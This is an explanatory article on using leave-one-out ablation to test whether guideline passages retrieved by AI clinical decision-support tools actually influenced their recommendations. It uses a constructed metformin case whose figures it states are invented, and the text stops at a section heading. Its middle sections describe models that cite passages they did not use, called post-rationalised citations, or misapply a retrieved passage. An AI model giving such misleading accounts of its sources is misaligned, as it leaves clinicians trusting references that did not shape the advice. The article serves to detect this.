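# Testing which retrieved guidelines influenced an AI clinical recommendation by removing them

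## How retrieved guidance becomes a clinical recommendation with citations

Clinical decision support tools are programs that help a clinician decide what to do for a patient. Many of the newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. When a clinician types a question, the tool searches a store of guidelines, drug labels and research papers and places the passages it finds in the model's prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then writes a recommendation that cites them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A passage is one retrieved piece of text, such as a single guideline recommendation, that can be removed from the prompt as a unit.

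When an AI tool cites a guideline beside a recommendation, the printed answer doesn't show whether the tool gave the recommendation because of that guideline, though readers will usually assume it did. One way to find out is ablation, which means removing the passage from the prompt, keeping everything else fixed, running the model again and measuring what changes. The effects this test can detect depend on how the tool puts passages into the prompt and how the model generates text from it.

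Clinicians use these tools heavily. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital counted 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians to OpenEvidence, the most widely used of these platforms in the United States, between January 2024 and June 2026. In the final month, 703,265 users were active. Of physicians' queries, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, where guidelines matter most. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data.

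### A constructed case: starting metformin at an eGFR of 38

For example, a clinician may want to know whether to start a patient with type 2 diabetes on metformin, the usual first drug for the condition, when the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is 38. The eGFR estimates how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres per 1.73 square metres of body surface, and 38 is well below normal. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so when they work poorly the drug can accumulate, and the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, rises.

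The FDA, the US drug regulator, set out the labelling rules for metformin in a 2016 safety communication. The drug is contraindicated at an eGFR below 30, meaning that the patient must not take it. Between 30 and 45, starting metformin "is not recommended". NDCList, a drug directory, has a copy of a metformin label from June 2026 with the same contraindication and a cross-reference to its dosage section.

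This patient falls in the band where the label advises against starting metformin but doesn't forbid it, so both the label and the evidence leave some room for judgement. In *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, an interview from the US institute for diabetes and kidney disease (NIDDK), a researcher describes a review of studies mostly of people with an eGFR between 30 and 60. The researcher says the studies consistently showed a benefit from metformin but were of fairly poor quality.

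Suppose that the search returns four passages:

- Passage A is the drug label's advice against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45.
- Passage B is a guideline recommendation that restates A.
- Passage C concerns patients who already take metformin: if their eGFR falls below 45, the clinician should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.
- Passage D is general advice that metformin is the first drug to try in type 2 diabetes, with no mention of the kidneys.

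The rule in C is real, and The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, prints it directly after the rule on starting the drug. B and D are invented, and an actual guideline might differ from the label at this eGFR. All probabilities for this case, here and later, are also invented to show how the arithmetic works, not measured from any model.

### From the question to the references

Developers of commercial tools publish little about how their products work, so one has to look at research systems for the usual design. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that researchers who tested OpenEvidence and a competitor against general-purpose models noted that the architectures, base models and training pipelines of such tools are not public. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues,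 2023) describes several research systems step by step. Of these, the pipeline of ALCE, a research project on answers with citations, is closest to the arrangement described above.

Before anyone asks a question, the developer cuts the source documents into passages and builds an index. When a question arrives, a search program scores the passages against it. Some programs look for shared words and give rare words more weight. Others convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so a passage on "renal impairment" can match a question about "kidney function". ALCE's pipeline retrieves the top 100 passages, and a second step narrows them to the few most relevant. Software then puts those passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite the passages used. The model writes an answer that includes reference numbers.

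In the metformin case, k is four. Passage C would probably rank high because it has the same drug, kidney measure and threshold of 45 as the question, although it concerns a different kind of patient. The search program scores each passage before the model writes anything, so the score can measure how close the passage is to the question but not how the model later uses it.

In this design, the model writes the reference numbers itself and has no log of the passages it used. It generates each number the same way it generates the rest of the answer, by predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. The number may well belong to the passage that shaped the sentence, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does.

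Some systems look for sources only after generating an answer. In RARR, another system that Worledge and colleagues describe, a model first generates an answer from the question alone. The system then searches the web, picks out short snippets of evidence and checks whether a snippet gives the same answer. A snippet found this way could not have influenced the first answer, which already existed. A third system retrieves text first and generates from it, but selects its attributions by ranking paragraphs on their similarity to the question. The references from all three designs could look the same to a reader.

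### Passages and weights as sources of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the probability of a whole response R, given a context C and a query Q, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

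p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the response's tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". In a RAG tool, the context C is the retrieved passages.

Suppose the answer so far is "At this eGFR, starting metformin is". With passages A to D in the prompt, the model gives "not" a probability of 0.94 as the next word, and then gives "recommended" a probability of 0.96. The probability of "not recommended" is therefore 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.90. The remaining 0.10 covers every other continuation. Some, such as "inadvisable", give the same advice, but others, such as "reasonable at a reduced dose", give different advice. Because the software usually draws each token at random in proportion to these probabilities, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

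The context C appears in every factor of the product, so a passage affects the answer by changing these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the numerical values set during training. If the metformin rule appeared often enough in the training data, the model can state it without any passage in the prompt. Such knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge.

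This second route is likely to matter a good deal for a medical tool. *OpenEvidence*, a published review of the platform, reports the company's claim that it trained its model on peer-reviewed medical science. The company says it first used freely accessible US government material, including the FDA's, and later used licensed content from publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If the claim is accurate, the weights may hold much of the same guidance that the search retrieves. The advice not to start metformin at an eGFR of 38 could then come from passage A, from the weights, or from both, with the weights supplying the general caution and the passage supplying the exact threshold. The recommendation and its citation might be identical in all three cases.

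### Existence, support and influence

A reference beside a recommendation raises three separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether it influenced the answer. Most public discussion has dealt with the first. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, point out that a reference implies both that a verifiable source exists and that it supports the claim. Language models can generate plausible references to nonexistent publications, and paper mills also fabricate references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a 2025 paper on a surgical technique in which 60% of the 30 references checked were made up.

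A RAG tool has some protection against fabricated references, because it can print the bibliographic record of a document that its search actually returned. Results for OpenEvidence are consistent with this. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) submitted 150 standardised prompts and analysed all 4,979 citations in the answers, about 33 per prompt. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They assessed whether the references exist and what their characteristics are, but expressly not whether they support the tool's clinical claims. They also did not test whether the references influenced the answers. An answer could list 33 genuine references even if the model drew on only two of them, or on none.

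There is already some evidence that AI tools can cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations, reports that the platform avoided fabricated citations but lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among its limitations.

Worledge and colleagues named the other two questions. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement. They describe three common checks, each looser than the last: the statement appears verbatim in the source, it paraphrases something in the source, or it follows logically from the source read in the context of the question. A clinical answer usually needs the last check, textual entailment. No label contains the sentence "Starting metformin is not recommended for this patient", but the sentence follows from passage A together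 with the eGFR in the question. One also has to decide how much text to check at a time. An answer might read, "Metformin is the usual first drug, but starting it is not recommended at this eGFR, so consider an alternative." Passage D supports the first clause, A or B supports the second, and none of the four passages supports the third.

Contributive attribution, which corresponds to influence, identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues reserved the term for training documents: a document contributes if a model trained without it would have answered differently. They proposed judging "differently" by meaning. If the model answers that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, a document counts as contributive when the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not when it would give the same length in metres.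 In the metformin case, a change from "not recommended" to "inadvisable" would likewise not count, because the advice is the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context instead, where it is far easier to test because removing a passage from a prompt requires no retraining.

A retrieved passage can support a recommendation without having influenced it, and the reverse is also possible. If the model states the rule from its weights and then adds a reference to B, B supports the sentence but had no influence on it. Such a reference is called a post-rationalised citation. If the model instead misapplies C, which concerns patients already on metformin, and writes that the clinician may start the drug after weighing benefits and risks, C influenced the answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this kind of error as a reason to study influence in its own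 right, because a search for supporting text may find nothing, while a contributive method should identify the passage that the model misread. Passage D could also influence the answer without being cited, by making a recommendation to start somewhat more likely.

The two properties also call for different evidence. Support is a relation between two texts. Worledge and colleagues note that the same corroborating sources would still apply if another model produced the same output. Influence depends on the particular model and prompt, so two tools could print the same sentence and reference even if A was decisive in one and had no effect in the other. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* quotes the emergency physician Kassel Galaty, who told NBC News, "I usually click through to the referenced papers." This sound habit can establish that a cited paper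 exists and, with careful reading, that it supports the recommendation, but it can't show whether the paper influenced the recommendation.

The labels and grades that OpenEvidence displays beside its references do not show whether a source influenced the answer. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains the labels "Top Journal", "New Research" and "Highly Relevant", the last of which means that the company's retrieval algorithm classified the source as directly usable for answering the question. A newer feature, EvidenceGrade, rates each cited paper from A to D for quality, certainty and relevance, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. This information is useful to clinicians, but it describes the source or its fit to the question, and a source could score well on every measure without affecting the answer. In a July 2026 press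 release, OpenEvidence (2026) described the graded evidence as "cited in and used to inform" each answer, but neither the labels nor the grades test whether the evidence informed the answer.

Comparing runs of the model would test this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reason that if part of the context actually led to a response, removing that part should substantially affect the response. For passage A, this means comparing the probability of "not recommended" when the prompt contains all four passages, 0.90, with its probability when the prompt contains only B, C and D.

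## Removing a passage and measuring the change

Testing passages A to D by ablation, one at a time, takes five prompts: the full prompt and four that each omit a different passage. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), a paper on reducing the compute such tests need, gives the general count as one run more than the number of sources.

### Saving the prompt and choosing the unit

The tester first saves the exact prompt that the model received. This includes the developer's standing instructions, any earlier turns of the conversation, the question, and the passages in their original order with their original numbers. The tester also needs the model version and its settings.

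A log of search results doesn't reliably show what was in the prompt, because a selected passage can be lost before it gets there. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which one step picks a Wikipedia page and a later step has to fetch its text for the model. They examined 1,463 cases in which the first step had picked the page that the dataset links to the question. A keyword search of the pages' text, using that page's own title as the query, left the page out of the top five results in 389 cases (26.6%). The best of their ranked searches left it out in 14. A tester who worked from a log of selected pages might therefore "remove" a passage that had never been in the prompt and record an effect of zero.

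The unit of removal can be a whole document, a single recommendation or a sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly removed sentences, but they let the choice depend on the application. For guidelines, the recommendation is usually the better unit, because removing one sentence from it can change the meaning of the rest. Passage C, for example, applies only to patients who already take metformin. Without the sentence that states this restriction, the passage would seem to apply to everyone, so the test would measure the effect of altering the passage rather than removing it. If A and D came from the same document, removing the whole document would give one figure for both passages, even though they may push the answer in opposite directions.

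Removing a whole paragraph and removing its sentences one by one sometimes give similar results. On questions that require facts from several documents, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the summed effects of removing each of its sentences. The two may differ more when sentences don't contribute separately, as in a recommendation made up of a rule, a condition and an exception.

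### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of a passage is the probability of the recommendation with all passages in the prompt, minus its probability without that passage:

effect of passage i = p(R | C, Q) − p(R | C∖{i}, Q)

As before, R is the response, C is the set of retrieved passages and Q is the question. C∖{i} is all the passages except i. If the probability of "not recommended" drops from 0.90 with all four passages to 0.60 without passage A, the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.30.

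An effect can also be negative. Removing passage D, the general advice to try metformin first, might raise the probability of "not recommended" to 0.93, an effect of −0.03. One scoring rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative effects to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. For clinical use, it seems better to keep the original figures, because they show which passages made the recommendation less likely and how large each effect was. If the only positive effects were 0.002 and 0.001, those passages would get shares of two-thirds and one-third, even though removing either one barely changed the probability.

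Researchers often subtract logarithms of the probabilities instead. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel define the effect as log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C∖{i}, Q), which for passage A is ln 0.90 − ln 0.60, or about 0.41. Logarithms suit long answers, whose probabilities are tiny because they are products of hundreds of factors, but subtracting them shows only the ratio between the two probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both give 0.69, although the first would change the advice in 45% of answers and the second in 1%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, and found that usually only a handful of sources were relevant, even in long contexts.

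The tester can compute these probabilities from the original response, without generating a new one. The software feeds that response back into the model one token at a time and records the probability of each token under the edited prompt. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its leave-one-out measure this way because scoring a fixed response takes much less computation than generating a new one. This method requires access to token probabilities. If a provider withholds them, the tester has to generate answers repeatedly and count how often each one occurs.

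If the probability of "not recommended" falls without A, then A was raising that probability, but the advice could still have come from the model's weights. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out scores could distinguish claims that a model took from a passage from claims that it took from its weights. It used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, AUROC was 0.541 to 0.667 for leave-one-out scores and 0.619 to 0.751 for removing the whole context. The paper attributes these results to deletion weakening support for every candidate answer at once without forcing a choice between them.

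### Deletion, placeholders, replacement and masking

Deletion is the simplest way to remove a passage, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it, though they also mention using a placeholder. Besides removing the content, deletion shortens the prompt and moves every later passage closer to the start. If the software also renumbers the passages, B changes from reference 2 to reference 1. This matters most when the tester scores the original response, which still contains the old numbers. A sentence that cites B as reference 2 would now point to C, and its probability could fall for that reason alone. Keeping the original numbers for the remaining passages avoids this problem.

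Replacing a passage with a placeholder, such as a line stating that passage 1 is unavailable, keeps the order and numbering of the other passages. But the model may respond to the placeholder by hedging or by advising the clinician to look for the missing source. Replacing the passage with unrelated text of the same length doesn't signal that a source is missing, and it also preserves the length of the prompt.

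*Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing influence through long conversations, uses masking. A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and a mask determines which tokens the model can use. Setting the mask to zero for one source prevents the model from using it but leaves its text in place, so the rest of the text keeps its position. Only someone who runs the model on their own computers can do this.

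| Method | What stays fixed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Wording and order of the other passages | Length, position of later passages, and numbering unless the tester keeps it |
| Placeholder | Order and numbering | Length, plus a notice that something is missing |
| Neutral text of equal length | Length, order and numbering | New content, which may have effects of its own |
| Attention mask | Length, order, numbering and text | The model's internal computation, in a way that no ordinary prompt would produce |

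The choice between deleting and replacing text can reverse a conclusion, at least at the level of single words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven fairly small models on four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation method had marked as most important, and either deleted the rest or replaced it with words from other examples. They then measured how often the marked tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement moved the result across their threshold for positive evidence. In the most extreme case, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the marked words beat random words 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. Deletion tended to give higher scores on short texts, but on long film reviews most models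 scored higher under replacement.

Changing 80% of a text is a much harsher edit than removing one of four passages, so the gap between the two methods may well be smaller for a clinical prompt. The paper's advice still seems sound: running the test with both methods, putting more trust in results that agree, and treating any gap as a measure of the uncertainty.

### Off-topic passages and the instruction to use only the context

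Neutral text can have a large effect of its own if the prompt tells the model to rely only on the passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on fact-checking questions, with three passages per question. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". In the main experiment, Fasolino used rules to alter facts in the passages, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Madrid. Of the answers that were correct with the original passages, 0.4% became incorrect when the rules changed nothing, and 72.0% became incorrect when they changed all three passages.

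The control conditions matter more for removal tests. Each consisted of 147 runs:

| Condition | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

The model could answer most of these questions from its weights, yet with off-topic passages it answered none of them. Even the original passages led it to miss some questions it had answered correctly without them. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly with no passages but abstained when the search had returned nothing useful. Fasolino notes that the runs without passages needed a different instruction, because a model can't answer "only from the context" when there is none, so 83.7% is not a strictly matched figure. The change of instruction is also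 the most likely reason for the contrast. The experiment covered one small model and 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, and a larger model might follow the same instruction less rigidly.

Suppose a tester replaces all four metformin passages with text about asthma inhalers and the model replies that it lacks information. The instruction alone could produce that reply, so the result would reveal little about what the metformin passages had added to what the model's weights already hold. Replacing only A is less drastic because B, C and D remain. The tester should still record abstention as a separate outcome, because a coding scheme with only two options might wrongly count "not enough information" as advice against starting metformin.

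### Wording, decisions and clinical importance

The probability of the original wording is precise and takes little compute to calculate, but it also falls when the model becomes more likely to give the same advice in other words. Such rewording could account for almost all of passage A's effect of 0.30. Suppose that A contains the words "not recommended", while B states the same rule differently. Phrases such as "inadvisable" and "best avoided" have a combined probability of 0.02 with all four passages and 0.31 without A. The total probability of advice not to start, across all wordings, is then 0.92 with A and 0.91 without it, so A's effect on the decision is only 0.01.

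The decision can also change while the wording barely does. In a 200-token answer about kidney function, monitoring and follow-up, a single "not" might determine the decision. If removing a passage halves the probability of that token and doesn't change the others, the log-probability of the response falls by 0.69. That is an average of about 0.0035 per token, which would be easy to dismiss, but about half of all new answers could now contain the opposite advice.

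Text similarity measures share this weakness. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses one such measure, BERTScore, alongside the drop in log-probability. BERTScore compares the original answer with a regenerated one using numerical representations of their words, so paraphrases can score highly. But two long answers that differ by one "not" may also score as nearly identical.

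One remedy is to score only the statement that matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by computing the probability of a selected phrase given the passages, the question and the part of the response before it. The selected phrase should begin where the response first states the rule. If the earlier part already reads "The label advises against starting below an eGFR of 45", the words "so starting is not recommended" will be likely with or without A, because the response already contains the rule.

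Coding the decision is another remedy. The tester can ask the model to end each answer with "start", "do not start" or "not enough information". *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions for a similar reason, since single-letter answers make it easy to check whether two runs agree. A tester with access to token probabilities can read the probability of each code directly; otherwise, they can estimate it by generating many answers and counting the codes. The request for a code has to appear in every version of the prompt, and it slightly changes the prompt from the one clinicians use. Having a person code the ordinary answers avoids changing the prompt but takes longer.

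Some testers may prefer to report the share of reruns whose decision changes. This figure needs a baseline, because decisions also change between runs of the same prompt. If the model advises against starting in 90% of runs, two independent runs of the same prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.90 × 0.10, or 18%. If removing a passage lowers the rate of advising against starting from 90% to 70%, a run with the passage and a run without it will disagree 34% of the time. Reporting 34% without the 18% baseline would make the effect look about twice as large as it is.

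None of these measures captures how much a change matters to the patient. Two answers may both advise starting metformin but at very different doses, or both advise against it when only one suggests another drug. A clinician who doesn't know which answer came from the edited prompt could grade each pair, for example from 0 for the same advice to 3 for a difference that could cause harm. Grading is slow, so it makes sense to grade only a sample of pairs, including some in which the coded decision did not change, and to rely on the coded decision for the rest.

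### Variation between identical runs

The software samples each token at random, so a tester who runs each version only once may mistake chance variation for an effect of removing the passage. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token.

In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero, and the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Many of these differences in wording would not change a clinical decision. One cause, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), is how graphics processors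 handle many calculations at once.

With some hosted models, the tester can't control the temperature. The same paper notes that GPT-5 doesn't offer the setting. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model says the service accepts a temperature but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, checked this with two identical requests at temperature zero. Both produced the same correct answer, but the reasoning shown with each differed token by token.

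Scoring a fixed response avoids sampling, but some variation remains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that they also shift between runs. The shifts were smaller in models with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Repeating the test is therefore most important for borderline cases, where a clinician is also most likely to want advice.

The order of the passages can also influence the answer. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on context allocation, review studies in which a model's accuracy depended on where a document stood in the prompt. Deleting A moves B into first place, where B might have more effect than it had in second. To separate the effect of removing A from the effect of moving B, the tester can run several shuffled orders, each with and without A, and average the results. This estimates A's effect across orders. Measuring its effect in the clinician's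 actual prompt still requires separate runs with the passages in their original order.

### Control runs

The simplest control is to run the unedited prompt again and treat the second batch as the edited one. Any difference between the two batches is noise. Fasolino added this control to the tampering experiment because a rounding rule in an earlier version could never return zero, which left one corrupted passage in the supposedly clean baseline. The new version checks that the two control prompts are identical to the byte and randomises which one runs first. The paired answers matched word for word in 88.4% of 147 runs, with 115 correct answers in one batch and 114 in the other.

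This noise had no direction, so it could be distinguished from an effect. In the faulty baseline, 14 answers were correct only with clean passages and 1 was correct only with the corrupted passage. In the true control, those counts were 1 and 0.

To measure the effect of removal itself, the tester removes a passage that should make no difference, since repeating the unedited prompt can't show that effect. Vohra and colleagues ran each of 64 question-answering items three times with the full prompt and three times without the passage linked to the answer. For 59 of the items, they also made three runs without a different passage, chosen to be similar in length and not to contain the answer. Removing the linked passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points (95% interval 68.8 to 85.4). When they removed the comparison passage, accuracy changed by 4.0 points,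 with an interval that included zero.

The size of that drop shouldn't be taken as typical, because Vohra and colleagues chose items that earlier runs had answered correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it. The comparison between the two removals is more informative, because it rules out shorter prompts as the explanation for the drop. The size of the drop also depends on the output measure. It shrank from 77.6 points to 48.5 when they scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one.

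Without a comparison with random removals, almost any removal can look important. Basu and Chakraborty tested their method, which includes this comparison, against an older one that reports only how far a score falls after removal. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 combinations of models, reasoning tasks and measures. In 49 of those 53, the older method gave a positive verdict even though removing random text lowered the score about as much.

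The control passage should also be on topic. Liu and colleagues tested how well several measures identified the documents that contained an answer. When the other documents came from unrelated questions, scores based on shared words or similarity were almost perfect. When the other documents concerned the same question but lacked the answer, those scores fell to chance, while the leave-one-out measure hardly changed. For the metformin case, a passage on how to store metformin tablets would make a better control than one on asthma. None of A to D would work as a control, since each could plausibly affect the advice. The tester would have to add the storage passage to every version of the prompt and remove it only in the control runs.

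### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether C affected the decision. They run the full prompt 20 times and get "do not start" 18 times, consistent with the probability of 0.92 above. They then remove C, run the prompt another 20 times, and get "do not start" 14 times. The estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

The uncertainty comes from the standard error of a difference between two proportions:

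√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 20) ≈ 0.122

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.04 to 0.44. The data are therefore compatible with C having no effect and with C adding as much as 0.44 to the probability. The formula is rough with so few runs. If 100 runs of each version gave the same shares, the standard error would be 0.055 and the interval about 0.09 to 0.31, which excludes zero. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side of the estimate would take about 460 runs of each version.

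The same arithmetic applies to the control, which removes the unimportant storage passage. If the recommendation is against starting in 88 of 100 runs without that passage, then removing C lowers the share by 0.18 more than the control does, with an interval of about 0.07 to 0.29. A tester who repeats the comparison for many passages should expect some false alarms, because on average one in 20 passages with no effect will have a 95% interval that excludes zero.

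More runs of the metformin case make the estimate for this patient more precise, but they provide no information about other patients, so a hundred runs still count as one case. Fasolino similarly had 147 runs per control condition but only 37 distinct questions, and calculated the intervals from the 37 questions.

### Verifying the replay before interpreting it

All of this assumes that the saved prompt reproduces the behaviour of the original system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure this before they interpret an edited run. They write about agents, models that carry out long tasks by calling software tools. They propose that before claiming that something in an agent's history caused a failure, a researcher should restore the agent to a saved point, change only that part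 of the history and let it continue. The researcher should also publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited reference run.

Their measurements show how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. Some tool calls failed at random. The five copies restored from each point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when 5% of calls failed and at 20 points when 20% failed. The saved file had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Once the file included it, the copies matched the original at all 24 points. The final score was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the error.

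Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, in which the restored run matches the original step by step, from distributional replay, in which repeated runs give the same results in the same proportions. Exact replay may be impossible on a hosted service. When they re-sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, none of the four pairs of outputs they could compare matched. On a system they ran themselves, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is very small, and the paper is a proposal. Neither of its measurements applies the full standard, and they have not yet run the larger experiment they outline, which would use control histories matched for length.

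With a clinical tool that answers from a single prompt, the tester has less to restore but can make the same mistake. Suppose the live tool advised against metformin in 45 of 50 test queries for this patient, while the saved prompt gives that advice in only 60 of 100 runs. The saved prompt could produce consistent results across runs and still lack something, such as an instruction that the provider's server adds to each request. The tester should decide in advance how large a gap between the live tool and the saved prompt is acceptable. Here the gap is 0.30, so a leave-one-out effect measured on the saved prompt might not apply to the tool that clinicians use.

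## What kind of cause a removal test detects

If the saved prompt reproduces the live tool, a difference between runs with and without a passage is causal evidence that including that text in that prompt changed what the model was likely to write. This claim is narrower than "the guideline caused the recommendation", though the two are easy to confuse.

### Observing a passage and setting it

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The lowest is association, which relies only on observation. Sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, which concerns the effect of changing something, such as doubling a price. Sales records alone can't predict this effect, because earlier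 price rises may have happened under different market conditions. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern a particular past case, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y when one observes x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when one sets x. His lecture *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines "do" precisely. One starts with a model in which a function determines each variable from its causes. One then deletes the function for X, puts a constant in its place and leaves every other function alone. In a RAG tool, the search program normally determines whether passage A is in the prompt. A tester who removes A overrides the search program and leaves the language model as it was. In this notation, the leave-one-out effect is:

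effect of A = P(Y | do(A present), b) − P(Y | do(A absent), b)

Y is the output the tester measures, such as the coded decision "do not start". The letter b stands for everything that stays the same: the question, the other passages, the instructions, the model and its settings. *When to Trust* (2026), a paper on retrieval from databases of linked facts, likewise calls each way of altering the prompt a treatment and the resulting change in the output a causal effect.

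The first term requires no edit to the prompt, because A was already there. It relies on the assumption that setting a variable to the value it already had does not change the outcome, which Tian and Pearl (2013) call consistency in *Probabilities of Causation*. The replay check described earlier tests something close to this assumption.

### Why the question can't confound the comparison

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the effect. In a tool's logs, the patient's condition is a likely confounder. A question about poor kidney function makes the search more likely to return passage A and the model more likely to advise against metformin, whether or not A is retrieved.

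Suppose that a log holds 1,000 questions about starting metformin, half of them about patients with low kidney function, and that the model takes its advice entirely from its weights. Passage A has no effect at all. The log could still look like this:

| Questions | Advice against starting, with A | Advice against starting, without A |
|---|---|---|
| Low kidney function | 405 of 450 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
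| Normal kidney function | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All | 410 of 500 (82%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

In the bottom row, answers given with A agree with it 64 percentage points more often than answers given without it. Within each kind of question, however, the rates are equal, and averaging over the two equal groups gives 50% both with and without A.

This correction works only if the analyst knows which features of the question affect both the search and the advice. Also, a search program usually returns the same passages for the same question, so even a long log may contain no run of this patient's question without A, and the comparison needs one.

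In a removal test, the tester decides whether A is in the prompt and keeps the question the same, so the patient's kidney function can't explain the difference between the two recommendations. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases on causal reasoning, lists the ablation study among eight valid causal designs, alongside the randomised trial. It summarises why the design works as "X removed; others fixed".

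A careless removal test can fail because something other than the guideline changes between runs of the full and edited prompts. For example, if a tester ran all the full prompts on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, and the provider updated the model in between, the update would be a confounder. Alternating the two prompt versions prevents this.

An edit can also change more than the tester intended. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added descriptions of race and sex to medical exam questions and found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer without a description. Their software kept a patient's age if the question opened with one and otherwise inserted 45. A question about a newborn could therefore begin by describing a 45-year-old. The edit still caused any change in the answer, but the reason might be the contradiction rather than race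 or sex. The researchers call the procedure a stress test "rather than a clean causal intervention".

### Similarity, attention and inputs that a program ignores

Similarity between a passage and an answer is correlational evidence because, like support, it depends only on the two texts. Attention weights come from the model, but they describe a single run and don't compare it with a run without the passage.

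*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example of how observed data can mislead. A program has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals the first, so the second has no effect. In the data, the two inputs always match, so the second predicts the output perfectly. When both inputs are 1, the output exceeds its average by 0.5. A method that divides this difference using observed probabilities assigns 0.25 to each input. If the method instead sets each input independently, it assigns zero to the second.

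Two guideline passages that the search always returns together could produce the same error. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the interventional and observational methods on a model that predicts loan default. Changing the features that the interventional method ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk far more than changing those the observational method ranked highest.

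Janzing and colleagues caution that saying a program's inputs cause its output describes only the program, not the world outside the computer. A large effect for passage A shows that the text influenced the advice, but it isn't evidence that metformin is dangerous at an eGFR of 38.

### The total effect of a passage's presence

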